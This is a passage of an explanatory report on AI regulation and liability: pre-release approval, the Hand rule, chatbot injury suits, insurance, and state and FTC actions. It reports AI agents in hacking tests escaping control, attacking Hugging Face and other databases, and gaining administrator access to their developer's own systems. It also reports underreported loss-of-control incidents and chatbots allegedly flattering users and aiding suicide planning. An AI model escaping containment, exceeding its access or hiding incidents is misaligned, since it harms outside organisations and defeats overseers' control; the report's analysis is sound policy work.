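A drug company knows roughly what it has to show. It gives the drug to some patients and a placebo to others, and compares how many in each group recover or fall ill. Nobody has an equivalent test for a model that can write poems, do a company's accounts and hack a server. A set of 500 hacking tasks covers only what its designers thought of, and users will think of other things. Spending more on testing doesn't always help either. Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological weapons risk gave ambiguous results.

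This is a serious problem for a full license. If a company must prove that its model is safe and there is no accepted way to do so, the decision will depend on how cautious the regulator is. It is less of a problem for a power to block releases, because testers can sometimes show that a model is dangerous even though they can't prove that one is safe. For example, if a model breaks into a well-defended test network in an afternoon, the government has reason to ask its developer to wait, even without a general theory of AI safety.

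Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues for a competitive market of independent verifiers because he thinks writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work. The law would set the goal, and licensed verifiers would keep improving their methods. That is a sensible approach to the methods, but under the bill developers would hire their own verifiers and may pick lenient ones. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act includes conflict-of-interest rules and licensing to address this, but they would help only if the Under Secretary were willing to take a license away.

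### Harm before release

Approval before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because one of the models that attacked it was still unreleased. The weaknesses in cryptography also came from unreleased models. Requiring approval could increase the risk from such models, because a company waiting for permission to sell its best model will probably keep using it internally.

Drugs, too, can cause harm before regulators approve them. The FDA never approved thalidomide in the 1960s, but the company that hoped to sell it in the United States had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors, and some pregnant patients took the drug. Companies must now submit their plans to the FDA before they first test a new drug on people, and they can go ahead after 30 days unless the agency stops them.

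A similar rule might work for AI. A developer would notify the government before first letting a new model act on its own with access to important systems, and could proceed after a fixed period if nobody objected. Developers produce many versions of each model, so the rule would have to apply only to a few major steps to avoid halting research. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment (ARI (2026)). That request fits the events of the summer better than a rule covering only release would.

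### Open weights and small companies

Once a model with open weights is released, anyone can download it, and the government can no longer stop it from spreading. This makes the case for requiring approval strongest for open models, but the objection is also strongest for them. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so testers have to judge what it can do without them, and a model that would be approved as an online service might be rejected as a download. A strict approval requirement could amount to a ban on powerful open models, which researchers and small companies rely on. It would also prevent little harm if an equally capable Chinese model was already available to download. The regulator should therefore consider how much danger a new model adds to what people can already get.

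Waiting also hurts some companies more than others. The imaginary company could survive a three-month review that cost it $1.25 billion in sales, but a startup with two months of cash could not. The proposals mostly avoid this problem by covering only developers that use enormous amounts of computing or have large revenues, and a company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford a short review. But the FRONTIER Act would let the government adjust its thresholds by regulation, as Restrepo (2026) notes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*. Officials could use that power to keep up with more efficient training, or to bring in small companies that Congress meant to leave out.

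### What else could officials do with a veto?

An official who can delay a model's release can ask for something unrelated in return for approving it. Suppose officials had been deciding whether to approve Anthropic's next release when the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. Even without rejecting the release, a slow review that cost the company $100 million a week might have been enough to change its position on autonomous weapons.

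Congress could make this kind of abuse harder by limiting the grounds for a block to a few severe dangers and requiring officials to give written reasons. It would also help to set a deadline and let the company release the model if the government missed it, though a determined official can extend a deadline by repeatedly requesting more data, as Kelsey did with good results. Appeals would have to be fast, because a company that wins in court after a year has already lost most of the model's value.

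The informal system VandeHei described has none of these protections. People who worry about political abuse of a formal veto have at least as much reason to worry about an informal one that officials can use in secret.

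## Can private lawsuits make developers careful?

A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, and people who have been harmed can sue without waiting for a government agency to act. A court also judges a model with evidence of what went wrong, while an official who can veto a release has to judge it before anyone knows how people will use it.

In the example of the two racing companies, each untested release cost bystanders an average of 5, and neither company took that cost into account. If the bystanders could sue and always collect in full, skipping the test would cost each company another 5. That is more than the 3 it gained by skipping, so both companies would test.

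### How much care does the law demand?

Most injury claims allege negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. Call the cost of a precaution B, the probability of an accident without it P, and the resulting loss L. Under the Hand rule, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

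B < P × L.

If a precaution only lowers the probability, P is the amount by which it falls. Suppose a developer is about to run a hacking test like OpenAI's, and an escape would do $500 million of damage to outsiders. (These numbers are invented.)

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of escape | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $10 million | $10 million |
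| Sealed network | $3 million | 0.5% | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Sealed network and constant monitoring | $6 million | 0.1% | $0.5 million | $6.5 million |

The sealed network costs $3 million and reduces the expected harm by $7.5 million, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. Monitoring costs another $3 million and reduces the expected harm by only $2 million, so the rule doesn't require it.

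Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. It would still choose the sealed network alone, because that row has the lowest total. But it would also have to pay for the remaining $2.5 million of expected harm, which victims bear under negligence, and this could lead it to cancel the test. A developer that values the test at $4 million would run it under negligence, where it costs the developer $3 million, but not under strict liability, where it costs $5.5 million. Strict liability also spares victims from proving which precautions were worth taking, which is difficult when the developer has most of the evidence.

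American courts mostly reserve strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for defective products. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that training and deploying advanced AI should count as unusually dangerous. Plaintiffs have so far relied more on product liability, which makes a company pay for injuries from a product with a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings.

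Strict product liability is less strict than it sounds when the complaint is about design. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test resembles the Hand rule, except that the company must prove the benefits are greater.

### When do lawsuits work better than regulation?

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability lawsuits with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and found that which works better depends on four factors.

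The choice between lawsuits and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its product better than a regulator does, the law should let the company choose its precautions and make it pay for mistakes. This favors lawsuits in AI, where developers know far more than governments. But the argument holds only if the company knows the risk, and Anthropic admits that it can't tell how much its models would help someone build a biological weapon.

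If a company can't pay for the harm it causes, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make it careful. A regulator that requires precautions in advance may do better in that case.

Shavell also asked whether victims are likely to sue. They may not if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later, or is hard to trace to its source. A hospital that loses its records to a hacker may never learn which AI model the hacker used. A family with a saved chat history is in a much stronger position to sue, which helps explain why most of the prominent injury suits are about conversations.

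The last consideration is the cost of running each system. Lawsuits are expensive, but mostly after somebody has suffered harm, while regulation imposes costs on careful companies too. Shavell concluded that society should often use both lawsuits and regulation. If complying with a regulation always protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have no reason to take precautions the regulator had overlooked.

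### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia of Florida brought the first prominent case in October 2024. She blamed the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, on his long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had just returned to Google under a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

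Garcia argued that the app was a defective product and that its makers had been negligent and had failed to warn families of the danger. The companies replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

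By early 2026 the two sides had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial and years of appeals, but it meant that no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling does not bind other courts, though it gave other families' lawyers an argument that had worked once.

### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines claim negligence and strict product liability. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026),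 an article from a University of Minnesota law journal.

In February 2026 a judge grouped this case with 11 others against OpenAI, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). Plaintiffs who asked for the grouping say OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that make people dependent on it. They cite its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its flattery, and the way it keeps conversations going. These are all choices a company could change, so they are easier to attack as design defects than any single sentence a model wrote.

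OpenAI supported grouping the cases and the Raines opposed it. A single judge can avoid inconsistent rulings and stop each family from paying for the same expert witnesses. But the order also paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned a judge. In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, that judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving the plaintiffs' team of lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was defective.

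The number of cases keeps growing. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits on behalf of individuals, and a mother filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes these cases, along with suits by eight state attorneys general. Google faces a claim that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

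Some suits concern people who never chose to use a chatbot, and these test whether liability can deal with externalities. One arose from a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. Another, in California state court, was brought on behalf of a woman whose son killed her and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The family also filed a federal suit on behalf of the son's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the state case was not enough reason to dismiss the federal one. That procedural ruling leaves open how far a developer must protect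 strangers from its users.

Private suits can move much faster when the law sets damages for each violation. Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books, and a year later the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the copies. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company copies willfully, so Anthropic could estimate how much it might lose. The Raines, by contrast, have to prove how a conversation affected one boy's state of mind, and a jury would then have to decide the damages for his death.

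### Which changes did the lawsuits cause?

The clearest effect of any of these suits came from a court order in April 2026. A woman asked a San Francisco judge to stop her ex-boyfriend from using ChatGPT to plan threats against her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order kept the company from restoring it and gave her lawyers evidence they might not otherwise have obtained.

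Changes to the products themselves are harder to attribute to lawsuits. Character.AI announced new protections for minors within a day of Garcia's suit. A year later it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, starting in November 2025. That meant giving up a popular feature, so it is better evidence of serious pressure than a new warning label. But the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and the day before the announcement, US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The lawsuits had prompted many of the news reports, so they were probably one of several causes.

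OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT one week after the Raines sued, and released them four weeks later. The company said it had already begun the work. The lawsuit may well have sped up the release, but OpenAI is less likely to have conceived and built the controls in five weeks. Meta announced similar controls that October, two months after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that had let its chatbots flirt with children. Press and political pressure can apparently produce such changes without a lawsuit from a bereaved family.

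OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at the center of the coordinated cases, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said few people still used the model. The company was also replacing its older models, so the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuits led to the removal.

### Europe makes it easier to sue

European families will soon have an easier route to compensation than the Raines have. By December 9, 2026, EU countries must write into national law a new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, or damage to private property and data. A developer can also be liable for a defect that it introduces in an update after the sale.

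The main problem for anyone suing an AI company is that the company holds the evidence. Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is at least likely and the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, though the company can try to rebut this. A breach of mandatory safety rules can create the same presumption, so a finding that a developer broke the AI Act could help its victims sue.

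The directive has large gaps, though. Only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Unless a country has opted out of this defense, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Frontier developers will probably use this defense often, since even experts can't reliably predict what a new model will do. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after the deadline.

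The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims, and let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. Business groups saw it as another layer of rules on top of the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an AI system must therefore rely mainly on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 countries.

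### What if the company can't pay?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It had been worth $1 billion in 2023. The company's filing cited possible litigation costs, but computing costs seem to have been a much bigger problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing reporting by 404 Media, put computing costs at $56.1 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. The company's total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost money even if nobody had sued.

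In December the company announced buyers, including one that bid more than $32 million for the app and its models and Disney, which bid $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid was in cash, and private suits over harm to children were still pending, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Lenders with collateral usually get paid first, and families with claims would have to share what is left with other creditors. Garcia also sued Google, which can afford almost any judgment, but not every small company has a partner with enough money to pay one.

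The possibility of bankruptcy also weakens deterrence. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $20 billion of harm, and could eliminate the risk for $50 million. The expected harm is $200 million, so the Hand rule requires the precaution. But the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it saves money by taking the risk.

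| Company's assets | Most it would spend to prevent the accident |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million |
| $5 billion | $50 million |
| $20 billion or more | $200 million |

The largest developers could pay for a $20 billion accident, but not for the catastrophes that worry many experts most. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a pandemic that killed a million people would count as $13 trillion of harm, more than any company is worth. Victims could collect even less than the company's market value, because its shares would collapse after such a catastrophe.

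### Would insurance help?

Governments could require developers to buy liability insurance. In the example, an insurer that covered the full $20 billion would have to charge at least $200 million if the company skipped the precaution, but could charge almost nothing if the company took it. Spending $50 million on safety would then save the company about $200 million in premiums, an incentive that the threat of a lawsuit could not provide.

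This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium regardless, and the company has even less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and nobody has a record of losses from catastrophes caused by AI. No insurer could pay $13 trillion either. The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power since 1957 by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and capping the industry's liability. Operators now share a pool of roughly $16 billion, and victims depend on Congress for compensation above the cap.

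Many insurers have been trying to avoid AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026 new standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, gave insurers an easy way to exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions are optional and mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business without cover may demand that the developer promise to pay for any harm, which would put some pressure back on the developer.

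Other insurers see a market in AI risks, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover for failures of AI products through insurers at Lloyd's of London. But the amounts available to frontier developers are small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 1.5% of the $20 billion accident. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims, which would compensate victims but bring in no outside insurer to check on safety.

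### Punishing near misses

Weil has proposed another solution, which is to make companies pay extra for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Courts can already award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would use them to charge a company for risking a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay.

In the example, the company ignores $190 million of expected harm because it would pay only $1 billion of the $20 billion. Suppose the same carelessness also has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident with $10 million of damage. If a court added $380 million in punitive damages after the minor accident, an amount the company could afford, the expected punitive payment would be $190 million. The company would then have good reason to spend $50 million on the precaution.

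That award would be 38 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the awards Weil proposes would often exceed that limit. Courts also usually require proof of malice or recklessness for punitive damages, while a company can cause a near miss through ordinary carelessness. A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. The proposal could also discourage companies from reporting near misses. OpenAI might have said less about the Hugging Face breach if each detail could have added millions to a punitive award.

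### The suit to halt frontier development

Compensation also can't help people who have died in a catastrophe. To prevent one, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings about catastrophic harm.

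The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better AI systems. The law lets a court order a company to stop a practice, but it doesn't provide for damages. The day after the nonprofits sued, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, so it was too early to look for any effect on the companies' products.

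The plaintiffs face several obstacles. As private plaintiffs, they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement if it spent its own resources responding to a threat to its mission, which may help the nonprofits. To call a practice "unlawful", they normally have to point to another law that it violates, and SB 53 regulates frontier models but doesn't ban building better ones. The companies' warnings that future models could be catastrophic are useful evidence that the danger is foreseeable, but they don't prove that the next model will be catastrophic.

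A judge may also hesitate to make such a large decision for the whole country. The court would have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, with far less technical help than a specialist regulator has and only the evidence the two sides present. A judge could more easily order something narrower, such as more secure isolation for the next hacking test. If the case gets past the early motions, the nonprofits could also demand internal safety documents and question executives under oath, which could produce useful evidence for regulators and other plaintiffs even if the judge never stops a model.

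## What can attorneys general and consumer regulators do under existing law?

California's attorney general can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without showing any loss, because he sues on behalf of the public. Rob Bonta used the law to sue OpenAI in San Francisco, four days after a group of nonprofits sued there under the same law to freeze frontier AI development. The nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, have to show that they lost money or property.

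Laws like this one are useful where AI laws leave gaps, because they cover almost any business. Every US state bans unfair or deceptive business practices in some form, and the FTC enforces a similar federal ban. None of these bans depends on how much computing a company used to train a model or on how many people an accident injured. A California official had said the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but Bonta could still sue over it.

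### How a safety promise becomes evidence

Legally, a company deceives people if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choices. The government usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to lie. If a company has published a safety promise, the government can use it as evidence of what the company said, but still has to find evidence of what the company did.

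In 2024 Texas used its existing consumer protection law to investigate Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarized patients' records for hospitals. The company advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to warn customers about harmful uses of its products.

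A vague promise such as "We take safety seriously" is much harder to challenge than a specific claim such as "We monitor every test," which can be shown to be false. The vague promise could describe almost any company, and courts usually treat such statements as boasts that nobody relies on.

The ban on unfair practices applies even when a company has made no promise. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and the chain accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. But to prove unfairness, the agency has to weigh harm against benefits, much as a court does under the Hand rule, which is harder than comparing a promise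 with the facts.

### Subpoenas, injunctions and consent orders

An investigation often starts with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. The FTC calls its version a civil investigative demand. If a company refuses to comply, the government must ask a judge to enforce the demand, so a company with good lawyers can sometimes delay for months.

If the government sues and wins, it can obtain an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If the company disobeys, a judge can fine it until it complies. In urgent cases, a judge can issue a temporary injunction before trial.

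Many cases end earlier with a consent order, in which the company accepts binding conditions, usually without admitting anything. These orders are especially important to the FTC because it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Once a company is under an order, each violation of that order can cost it more than $50,000. Facebook paid its $5 billion penalty at this stage, seven years after its first order. A frontier developer without such an order has little reason to fear an immediate FTC fine, but many states can penalize it for a first violation.

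### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The same day, he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

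California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising to run its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

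The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. This claim covers a gap in the deception theory, which works best when a company's customers suffer the harm. The agents could get into Hugging Face whether or not it believed OpenAI's promises, and they could have attacked an organization that had never heard of OpenAI.

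The state alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information, as well as Hugging Face. It alleges that they also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A court would need to check that both figures count the same kind of event. If they do, the investigation uncovered more than 50 incidents that had not been made public under SB 53. But Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

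OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published detailed technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with Bonta's office.

OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out has some force, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into other organizations' systems. Many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, according to testimony to Congress cited in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But common practice isn't a complete defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for failing to carry working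 radios, even though few of its competitors carried them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. And if OpenAI made false claims about its own tests, similar accidents at other companies wouldn't excuse those claims.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its models attacked Hugging Face, but the state still has to prove that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading, that the company knew its safeguards were inadequate, and that its testing legally amounts to a nuisance.

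California wants a judge to stop the alleged practices and make OpenAI remove the danger. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If both defendants were liable for every violation, they would owe $400,000 for 80 incidents, or $5 billion if the court instead counted a million Californians who had received a misleading statement.

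The larger figure is conceivable. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge counted misleading brochures and other communications as separate violations. But judges have a lot of discretion over the count and the amount, so OpenAI can't confidently predict its penalty. A court order could matter more than the money if it required outsiders to inspect the test environment.

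### Florida and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT five months before California did. The state accuses the company of hiding serious risks and marketing the chatbot to children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts and runs to more than 80 pages (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of the gunman in the Florida State University shooting.

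In August, 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the Hugging Face attack. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show it could run them safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

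| | Florida's suit, June | 15-state letter, August | California's suit, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | ChatGPT and its marketing | Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face attack and other failures in testing |
| **Legal basis** | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud, public nuisance | Possible violations of consumer and privacy laws | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
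| **Target** | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group |
| **Money sought** | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, profits | None | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, restitution, profits |

Florida's penalties could also be large. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. Florida could also make Altman pay personally, but it would have to show that he took part in the deception or was otherwise responsible for it, which is harder than proving a claim against the company.

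The August letter has no such force, so OpenAI could lawfully ignore the demand to stop testing unless a judge ordered it to comply. The demand to preserve records is harder to ignore, because a court may punish a company that destroys evidence when it knows a lawsuit is likely. The letter claimed only that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", according to City & State Pennsylvania's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*.

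Eight more states sued OpenAI in separate state courts on October 14, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users. Arkansas also wants a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). Separate suits can lead to conflicting orders, and a company that offers one product nationwide may end up following the strictest. OpenAI said it wanted to work with the states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

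A company already under such an order, for example to limit teenagers' use of its apps, may want its rivals to do the same. After Meta settled with nearly every state in August, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar child-safety measures, according to the Associated Press's *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026).

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials would make sense in a deception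 case, where the agency would need to compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally.

On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, which it did not name.

In these reports, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law. The incidents are not in doubt, because both companies disclosed some of them, but an incident doesn't prove that a company deceived anyone or treated consumers unfairly. The FTC would also have to explain how an attack on another business injured consumers.

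An investigation can be costly even without an accusation. Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors the day the FTC demanded the testimony, and it warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Some investors will offer less for a company facing that uncertainty.

### The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had more leverage over OpenAI in 2025 because it needed their cooperation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) told Bonta, California's attorney general, that its founders had thought a public charity would best serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. Bonta's office supervises charitable assets, and San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California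 Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* argued that he could make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there.

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company that could raise money and eventually sell shares to the public. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. Because delay would have been so expensive, the two attorneys general could bargain for safety terms that no AI law required.

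They agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the plan. OpenAI signed California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Jennings issued a separate statement with her conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, counts 20 concessions in the two documents. The main ones on safety and oversight are:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the exclusive right to appoint and remove the company's directors, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.
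- The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can control safety procedures and halt the release of a model, as Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) explains.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
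- Senior members of the company must report to the attorneys general every quarter on its progress toward the mission, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

The attorneys general can go to court if they think OpenAI has broken these terms. Users and other members of the public can only ask them to act, as a coalition including Economic Security Project did when it urged Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sold shares to the public.

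OpenAI met the deadline for independent directors about six weeks early by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered overruling the company on safety, most of the directors voting would be deciding whether to overrule a board they sit on.

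The agreements played only a small visible part in the response to the Hugging Face attack. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Jennings's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, a year after approving the restructuring. California named the Foundation as a defendant, but the title page of its complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws. The promise to ignore shareholders' financial interests would be hard to enforce in such a case because California would need evidence of why the directors had approved a test, such as minutes or emails. For a deception claim, it can start from OpenAI's public statements. Bonta also had to use subpoenas to learn about the incidents, so he had evidently not learned enough from the quarterly meetings.

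### What must a public benefit corporation do?

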